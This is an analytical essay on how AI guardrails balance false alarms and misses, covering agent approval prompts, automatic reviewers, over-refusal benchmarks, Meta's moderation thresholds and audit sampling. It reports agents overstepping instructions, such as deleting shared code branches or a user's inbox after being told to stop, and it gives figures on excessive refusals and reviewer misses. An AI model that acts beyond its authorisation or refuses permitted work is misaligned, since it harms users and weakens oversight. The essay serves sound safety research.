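Privacy is a stronger reason for restraint, especially when most flags are wrong. Police can do harm by showing up at the home of someone who was writing a crime novel, and OpenAI has said this is why it tries to avoid needless visits. It also gives governments user data only in response to a valid legal demand or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Privacy is a weaker reason once a reviewer has read the conversation and judged the danger credible, as the plaintiffs allege happened here. The question then is how much risk justifies telling the police.

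The explanations call for different remedies. Sending reviewers fewer false alarms would help if they were overloaded, but it would not change a rule against reporting. To identify overload, a company would need to check whether reviewers dismiss more flags when they have more to read, similar to what Ancker and colleagues did with clinicians.

One-sided feedback can also shape a deliberate policy. Someone OpenAI wrongly reports to the police will probably complain, but outsiders usually don't learn of a threat it wrongly failed to report unless someone carries it out.

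## Approval prompts for AI agents

Approval prompts are the AI guardrail most like a hospital alert, because a person sees the warning and decides whether to go ahead. Coding agents show them before running commands that the user's settings don't already allow, and agents that handle email or shopping can ask before sending a message or spending money.

The user knows what they wanted, so they can catch an agent that does more than that. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old "branches", or parallel versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

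Catching a harmful action depends on the user understanding the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effects clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

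### From single approvals to automatic modes

Users who tire of prompts can give up control in stages. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. They can also write a rule that always allows certain commands, or turn the prompts off.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One had a rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with all the checks off.

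Users write these exclusion rules themselves, often to get rid of an interruption. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

Automatic modes keep the check but give it to an AI model. OpenAI released one for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit the project's files but can't use the internet. When it needs to do something outside, a separate model decides whether to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

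- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review
- 713 went outside with the reviewer's approval
- 7 met a refusal, after which Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three

Without Auto-review, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly, and returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

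### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which had earlier put the figure at 93%. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does.

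A high approval rate is also what a careful user would produce if nearly every command were safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer refused only 7 of 720 requests, or about 1%. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous (an invented figure), and compare two users:

- a careful user refuses all 10 dangerous commands and 20 harmless but unwanted ones, and so approves 97%
- a careless user refuses 30 harmless commands and none of the dangerous ones, and also approves 97%

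Telling these users apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Refusals fell from about 17% to 5% as sessions went on, which is what fatigue would produce. But testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have already had the habit of approving prompts, or may not have understood the command. They also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Developers protecting their own company's database would probably do better, though nobody has measured how much.

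Developers describe themselves as more careful than the overall approval rate suggests. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno's questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If these self-reports are accurate, the overall approval rate doesn't show how much more closely developers review riskier requests.

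Developers who check an AI agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

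Seventy percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless, but these figures give little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents would make them more careful.

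### How oversight changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

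Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and interrupting when they want to. This is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The interruptions are evidence that users are paying attention, but not that they are looking for danger.

An interruption can also come too late. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Such cases may be rare, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API are irreversible. But that estimate relies on classifications by Claude, which often couldn't see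 the customer's wider system.

Some evidence of habituation comes from a related task, reviewing code that agents submit to open-source projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's early and late decisions. Approval of agents' submissions rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of human submissions fell over the same period. The rise remained after controlling for the date, so better models are unlikely to fully explain it. However, reviewers may also have learned when an agent's work deserved trust.

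### What browser warnings reveal about habit

Browser and phone warnings have been studied for longer than AI approval prompts. People can become desensitised to them, or habituated, almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains for *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* and found that activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

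Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer, scanning their brains and tracking their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to security warnings recovered partly overnight, but not enough to prevent an overall decline. In a separate three-week experiment, people saw permission warnings as they installed phone apps, and heeded them less and less. The decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance, for instance with a new colour or animation. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the improvement from varied warnings at 20%.

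Vance and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo's team that closely resembles Anthropic's. People clicked through the same message repeatedly before its content changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. Anthropic's testers refused almost exactly the same share of dangerous commands. The match is partly luck, but both experiments suggest that people stop reading a familiar dialog box even when its text matters.

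People don't ignore every warning, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that browser warnings were ineffective, but users clicked through only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, which were nearly always correct.

Certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity, were often false alarms caused by a badly configured site. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 33% of the warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Firefox required three clicks to proceed and remembered the exception by default, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on the next visit. They also found that people paid less attention when they saw warnings more often. After Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to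 steer people towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

Agents' prompts are much more like Chrome's old certificate warnings than its malware warnings, because they are frequent, usually concern something harmless and often take a single click to dismiss. The browser evidence therefore gives some hope that people would read the prompts if they appeared less often and a larger share of them concerned real risks.

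### What the automatic reviewer misses

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the real dangerous actions in the company's small test and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but only 0.7% of hidden instructions planted by an attacker.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't clearly authorised the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A human check would be most useful in these cases, where the classifier is weakest, because an attentive user could immediately say whether they had agreed.

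Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This favours auto mode, but users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out harmful sessions that the safety systems failed to flag.

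Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial safety improvement for people who had turned approval prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How many prompts are too many?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that asking a person to approve every action can be less safe than asking about fewer. Turan labelled 125 agent actions by hand, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and had an AI model rate them in the role of three reviewers. The three reviewers agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so which prompts count as unnecessary depends partly on how much risk someone will accept.

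Turan then simulated a guardrail that gives each action a risk score and sends actions that score at or above a threshold to a person. The simulated person catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity. After that, their chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, their chance would be 80% at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

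| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share of actions to send | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue and tested no people, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. The best share also depends on the length of the list. With only 20 actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would never tire, and sending everything would be safest. Turan also judged that 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking, a far higher proportion than in ordinary work. The 64% to 72% range is therefore no guide for a real product. The simulation is more useful as a precise statement of the harm in a needless prompt, which may use up attention the reviewer needs for a later one.

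In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts didn't help people supervise an AI assistant. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, reviewed 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group had to approve or refuse all 18. For another group, an AI model allowed eight actions automatically and left the other ten, including all seven that overstepped, to the participants. The group with fewer prompts blocked 53.9% of the overstepping actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that reviewed everything.

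The session was probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the result doesn't refute Turan. Some of the seven actions were also fairly harmless, and most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport. But the result suggests that people approve many unrequested actions even when they aren't tired.

Participants in a third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved 67% of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that saw every prompt. Yan recruited some extra participants only for this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

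Removing routine prompts still makes sense, because people who approve nearly everything provide little protection. The prompts most worth keeping are for actions that are hard to undo or that the user may not have authorised. Developers seem to want roughly this. In Wu's survey, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. For a few actions, a prompt may be the wrong tool. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that is meant to leave the mode or run the command themselves. The classifier can still miss such an attempt.

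Automatic review also changes what users can report. They no longer see each action before it happens, so they may not notice a miss until something breaks. They also notice fewer false alarms, because the agent often finds another way without asking them. That should mean fewer complaints pressing the classifier's owner to loosen it, but also less information from users about both kinds of error.

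## Whether guardrails have become more permissive

Users can't reliably count misses, so evidence that guardrails have loosened has to come mainly from tests. The clearest sign would be a rise in misses over time, either on a fixed set of harmful requests or on comparable samples of real traffic. A fall in refusals of harmless requests isn't enough, since it can also happen when guardrails get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Few published measurements meet this standard, because many count only false alarms and companies often change the tests that count misses.

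### Tests of needless refusal

Researchers have built public collections of harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 harmless questions, many containing an alarming word, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, has about 80,000 harmless prompts that a language model generated to resemble harmful ones. It also includes a smaller set of toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

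*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on thousands of prompts from ten public collections and found that nearly every model gets nearly the best possible score on the classic over-refusal sets. These older sets can therefore no longer reveal much loosening.

Over-refusal remains common in newer kinds of models. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take audio, using requests that seem harmful but aren't. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Refusals fell when the researchers also described the background in writing, so the models had probably made too little use of the audio.

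A model can also have a low refusal score even if the released product blocks many requests, because many tests examine the model without its classifiers. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But the testing company Vals AI reported that the released product refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Both figures can be right because the classifiers blocked questions that the model itself would have answered.

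### Recent Claude models on the same test

Anthropic's September 2026 system card allows a fairly clean comparison because the company ran its recent models on the same prompts. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages and include both harmful requests and sensitive but harmless ones. Anthropic tested the models without its classifiers, once through the API with no standing instructions and once with the instructions used in Claude.ai, its chat product.

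| Model | Released (2026) | Harmful requests helped, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmful requests helped, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 3.1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | June | 3.3% | 0.59% | 0.8% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | July | 3.7% | 0.09% | 1.5% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 5.3% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.34% |

Fable 5.1's trained refusals were more permissive than Fable 5's. Through the API, it helped with 5.3% of harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5, a difference well outside the margins of error. Anthropic traced most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly, so it counted many such answers as harmful even when they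 discouraged drug use. Some public-health workers would give the same advice, so some of the additional answers graded as harmful may not be mistakes.

The results are better for Claude.ai, where Fable 5.1 helped with no more harmful requests than Fable 5 and refused fewer harmless ones, as we would expect if it had become better at telling them apart. With the standing instructions, Fable 5.1 helped with harmful requests about one eleventh as often as without them, a much larger difference than any between the models. The instructions are easy to edit, and businesses using the API write their own. A company that wants to detect whether guardrails are loosening would therefore need to retest whenever the instructions change, as well as when it releases a new model.

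Comparisons over a longer period are less reliable. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reported that the miss rate on harmful requests fell from 2.7% for Opus 4 to 1.2% for Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reported a rate of 0.2% for Opus 4.5, released that November, and described the test as saturated. Opus 4.5 also refused more harmless requests (0.23%, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1), so its lower miss rate may come partly from greater strictness.

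Anthropic changed its test between these figures and Fable 5.1's 5.3%, so the apparent 24-fold rise in misses in less than a year is not a like-for-like comparison. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had added a category for illegal drugs and split or merged others by April 2026. Illegal drugs later accounted for most of Fable 5.1's shortfall. In the Mythos Preview card, the new model's harmless response rate was 1.4 percentage points below that of Opus 4.6. Comparisons within each card suggest that misses fell during 2025 and rose modestly between some models in 2026.

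### Why OpenAI's newer tests favour newer models

OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. Its GPT-5.4 model did about as well as GPT-5.2 on standard safety tests, and significantly better on self-harm and non-violent illegal activity, according to a summary by the website AI Productivity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests and refused fewer harmless requests.

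OpenAI had by then replaced its older standard tests, which recent models found too easy, with difficult conversations drawn from real use. It warns readers not to compare scores across system cards. The new tests also give older models a handicap, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model and a new one each mishandle 5% of harmful requests, but that their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the old model's failures:

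- the old model gets 0% right
- the new model gets about 95% right

The new model looks far safer, although both are equally good on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's test is less extreme, since its older models score above zero, but the same effect could account for some of Astra's lead. OpenAI similarly says it expected earlier models to do poorly on one of its jailbreak tests because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Astra also did better against attackers that adapt over several messages and that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise particular attacks.

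### Tracking refusals from outside

Independent researchers can repeat the same test without depending on a company's choice of prompts. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about subjects such as religion, policing and immigration. The researchers chose Wikipedia because its neutral text should rarely break a content rule. Almost every refusal is therefore a false alarm, and the system can't measure misses, where a model allows text it should have refused.

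Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. This fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less, but most of the drop seems to have little to do with safety. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the rates are nearly the same:

- GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2%
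- GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1%

This is only a rough correction, because models' stated reasons aren't reliable. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat one page on the grounds that it was too long, but repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Dai and colleagues also found that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly changed or left out text without openly refusing, but didn't count these responses as refusals.

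The models became stricter in both of the sudden changes the researchers examined, and OpenAI had announced neither change. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's soon reached 30%. The rise for GPT-5 came from only two pages, so the researchers repeated some prompts 100 times with GPT-4.1 to check whether chance could explain the pattern. GPT-4.1 openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times, but never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. The tightening on abortion was therefore probably real. It coincided with the passage of a Texas bill on abortion pills, though the researchers could only speculate about a connection.

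SpeechMap, a volunteer project, asks models to help write controversial speech and scores how often they fully comply. Its early results suggested that OpenAI's models had become more likely to avoid political prompts, according to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*. A later ranking of 19 companies, based on their recent models, put Elon Musk's xAI first, OpenAI sixteenth and Anthropic eighteenth.

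One company also loosened a model in response to SpeechMap's scores. xAI's Grok 4 Fast complied with about 78% of requests, while the company's models usually exceeded 90%. After SpeechMap published this, xAI changed the model's standing instructions, and compliance rose to 94% in one mode and 98% in the other. SpeechMap's author called this the project's first major success. The change may well have been an improvement for political speech, but the score rises whenever a model refuses less, so it can't show whether the same change weakened refusals elsewhere. A public ranking like this can add to one-sided feedback much as complaints do.

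Small changes in SpeechMap's scores may come from how it scores answers. It uses an AI model to classify each answer as complete, evasive or a refusal. When SpeechMap switched from GPT-4o to Grok 4.1 Fast for this task and re-scored 569,000 old answers, about 5% of the classifications changed. The overall compliance rate moved by less than 0.2 points, but Anthropic's score for the same answers fell from 42.9 to 39.3. Anyone who compared scores from before and after the switch without re-scoring the old answers could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had become stricter.

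Models from different companies also behave very differently at any one time. For *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked models for material criticising political leaders and governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about countries with permissive ones. Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for political flyers, while Claude, Llama and DeepSeek were among the models behind the difference in refusal rates, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. The study tested the models at only one point in time, so it can't show whether any of their guardrails had loosened.

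A fall in open refusals can also overstate how permissive models have become. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, reports that when Princeton researchers asked for social media posts opposing a view, some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time. A test that looks only for refusals would count those posts as compliance.

### Meta's higher thresholds

Social media offers better data on both kinds of error. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters on Facebook and Instagram removed a post. Meta would also stop scanning for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. He acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

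Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were wrong. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, after raising thresholds, switching off automated systems that made too many errors, and sometimes requiring several layers of review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

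These figures alone don't show that Meta's judgement improved. As Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes less content will make fewer mistakes anyway. It also noted that Meta was acting on much less bullying and finding less of it before users reported it.

Meta also estimates misses. It labels samples of content to work out what share of views go to posts that break its rules, a figure it calls prevalence. For most types of violation, prevalence stayed about the same in the first half of 2025. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was the main exception:

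| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and labelling |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta attributed a further rise in misses from April to June 2025 entirely to its efforts to reduce mistakes. This is unusually direct evidence, because the company measured its own misses and concluded that cutting false alarms had increased them. Meta noticed the problem within months and said it had taken steps to limit it.

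The threefold rise over the whole period is much weaker evidence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that changes in how reviewers labelled the samples caused most of the increase that quarter, so the later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the fall at the end of 2025 to better-adjusted detection, and the next rise may reflect wars or other news more than any change to the filters.

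Meta later reduced one type of violation without a clear rise in false alarms. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after the company used language models to close gaps in enforcement. About 91% of Facebook removals were correct at the end of that period, up from just over 90% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That figure covers all removals, so the rate of mistakes about nudity could have changed without noticeably affecting it.

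Social media is an imperfect guide to AI guardrails. A chatbot's answer usually reaches only the person who asked for it, so other people can rarely report it as they can a violent video. Meta also made one large, announced change, so its experience is weak evidence about the effect of many small ones. The harms are also very different, since one useful answer about making a biological weapon could do more harm than thousands of views of a violent post.

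### A classifier that improved in both directions

Anthropic's classifiers for the most dangerous subjects are the best evidence that guardrails can raise fewer false alarms without protecting less. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the first practical version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more. A year later, the successor system refused 0.05% of real queries.

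The successor also resisted attack better than any other system in the later study. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that hired attackers found about one serious weakness in it per 198,000 attempts. No attacker found a single technique that could extract answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The system increased computing costs by only 3.5%. A higher threshold couldn't have both reduced refusals and strengthened resistance, so the system had probably become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

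The size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals matches the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures come from different samples of traffic, and one measures extra refusals while the other measures all refusals. The attack rate probably reflects a single discovery, so a small difference in luck would have changed it a lot. It also depends on the attackers' skill and doesn't estimate how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use.

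### How the direction differs by subject

The evidence suggests that xAI has loosened its guardrails on political speech and that OpenAI's changes have been mixed. xAI changed Grok 4 Fast after outside criticism of the model's refusals. Nobody has tracked misses, partly because people disagree about which political requests a model should refuse.

Rules on sexual content have moved in different directions for adults and minors. OpenAI deliberately changed what it allows when it promised erotica for verified adults, so answering those requests wouldn't count as a miss. OpenAI reports that Astra followed the company's stricter rules on sexual content for users under 18 better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The Claude models in Anthropic's September comparison gave harmless answers to at least 99.8% of single harmful requests about child safety. In longer conversations without standing instructions,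 they behaved appropriately 84% to 89% of the time, and the differences between them were within the margins of error.

On self-harm, conversation length matters more than the model's release date. Each of these Claude models answered about 99% or more of single risky messages safely. In long conversations through the API, Mythos 5 responded appropriately in 54% of cases, Opus 5 in 69% and Fable 5.1 in 60%, with margins of error of 9 to 14 points, so there is no clear trend. The instructions in Claude.ai raised the results to between 90% and 100%. Anthropic found some regressions on suicide and self-harm in June and relied largely on those instructions to correct them. OpenAI reports gains for Astra on difficult self-harm conversations. User complaints helped prompt the company's October 2025 promise to relax mental-health restrictions, but these results don't isolate the effect of that change.

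In cybersecurity, models themselves have generally become stricter about harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI may have drawn the attempts from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, much as it would if its threshold for refusing had been lowered. Anthropic loosened Fable 5.1's classifiers partly because users complained, but the classifiers still block more defensive work than those on Opus 5.

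Anthropic sharply tightened its biology guardrails in June 2026 and loosened them in August, but they remain stricter than those on its earlier models. The August update is one of the changes most clearly linked to user complaints, but its effect on dangerous requests is unknown because no miss rates have been published. Meta is still the only company here to attribute a measured rise in misses, in its case for violent content, to its own efforts to reduce false alarms.

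## Measuring what a guardrail misses

Meta could link a rise in violent content to its own changes because it regularly labels samples of what people see, whether or not anyone has complained. An AI company can run a similar audit by drawing a random sample of the requests its guardrail let through and having reviewers decide which ones the guardrail should have flagged.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has run daily audits for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, found that the share of views that went to rule-breaking content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports are a poor substitute for an audit. Drug regulators' guidance also tells companies not to use voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the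 scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

### How many cases an audit needs

Misses are rare, so a small audit will usually find none, even if the guardrail has a serious weakness. If a share p of unflagged requests is harmful, the chance that n random ones include no harmful request is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

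If a problem appears in none of n cases, the upper 95% bound on its true rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who took the painkiller methoxyflurane. According to *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, if none of them had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000.

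To show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 unflagged requests are harmful, a company would need to review about 300,000 of them and find none that are harmful. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or about five full-time reviewers for a year. If the reviewers found one harmful request, the company would need to review about 474,000 in total to support the same claim.

Even an audit of 300,000 unflagged requests may not be enough. In the earlier rare-harm example, the guardrail missed 5 harmful requests in a million, and 20 after its owner raised the threshold. The audit would find 1.5 misses on average before the change and 6 after it. It would usually detect this fourfold rise, but would probably overlook a rise of 50%. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes YouTube's audits, says that an estimate accurate to within 20% needs roughly 100 confirmed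 violations. At 5 misses per million, an audit would need to cover 20 million requests to find that many.

To estimate the share of harmful requests that a guardrail misses, reviewers must check a sample of flagged requests as well as audit unflagged ones. The flagged sample lets them estimate how many harmful requests the guardrail caught.

### Sampling near the threshold

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort if they concentrate on requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a guardrail lets through a million requests, 50 of them harmful, and the company can afford to review 20,000 (all figures invented):

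| Score | Requests | Harmful | Reviewed | Misses found, on average | Requests each case represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Lower | 980,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 98 |

A plain random sample of 20,000 would contain one miss on average, while this one contains about 20. The company must then reweight the results, because it sampled more heavily where misses were common. Each miss near the threshold counts as 2 and each of the others as 98, so the average estimate is 20 × 2 + 0.1 × 98, or about 50, which is the correct total.

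But in about nine audits out of ten, reviewers will find no misses among the lower-scoring requests. By the rule of three, finding no misses in a sample of 10,000 is compatible with up to 294 misses among all 980,000 of these requests (3/10,000 × 980,000). The audit therefore gives a precise estimate of the harmful requests that the classifier nearly caught, but almost no information about those it scored as clearly harmless, which would include a well-disguised attack.

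Liu describes how this blind spot can become permanent. If past samples found no violations at low scores, reviewers who follow a simple formula may stop sampling there, while people who want to break the rules switch to material that scores low. To prevent this, Liu recommends drawing part of the sample, typically 10% to 50%, in proportion to ordinary traffic. Liu also shows that the best sampling rate rises with the square root of the risk, so if one request is 100 times as likely to be harmful as another, reviewers should be only ten times as likely to sample it.

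Pinterest gives every item some chance of selection in its samples but favours those with many views and high risk scores. Adding the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a severe decline in the quality of the scores made the estimates 63% less precise but did not bias them. Relying too heavily on the scores widened the margin of error, which at the most extreme setting was nearly three times as wide as at the recommended one.

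### Reviewers' errors and users' privacy

Audits also have a base-rate problem. Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Suppose such a model catches every violation but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. If 0.1% of all items are violations, about half of the items it flags will be harmless. If only 5 in a million are violations, it will flag about 1,000 harmless items for every 5 violations.

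A standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, uses the labeller's known error rates. If f is the share of harmless items it marks as violations and r is the share of violations it recognises:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

With a measured share of 0.19%, f at 0.1% and r at 90%, the true share is about 0.1%. But if f were 0.15%, the estimate would fall to 0.04%, so the correction is unreliable when misses are very rare. Having people check every item the model marks is safer, although they still won't see the violations the model overlooked.

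People disagree as well. Dobi and colleagues say that the labeller's false positives are usually borderline items, which experts then settle. Experts also maintain a "golden set" of labelled examples for checking labellers, according to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026). Reviewers can easily differ by more than the change an audit is meant to detect. In Turan's test of agent actions, the pragmatic reviewer called nearly twice as many actions safe as the cautious one did. A company that changes its reviewers or their instructions should therefore have the reviewers relabel some old cases before comparing new results with earlier ones.

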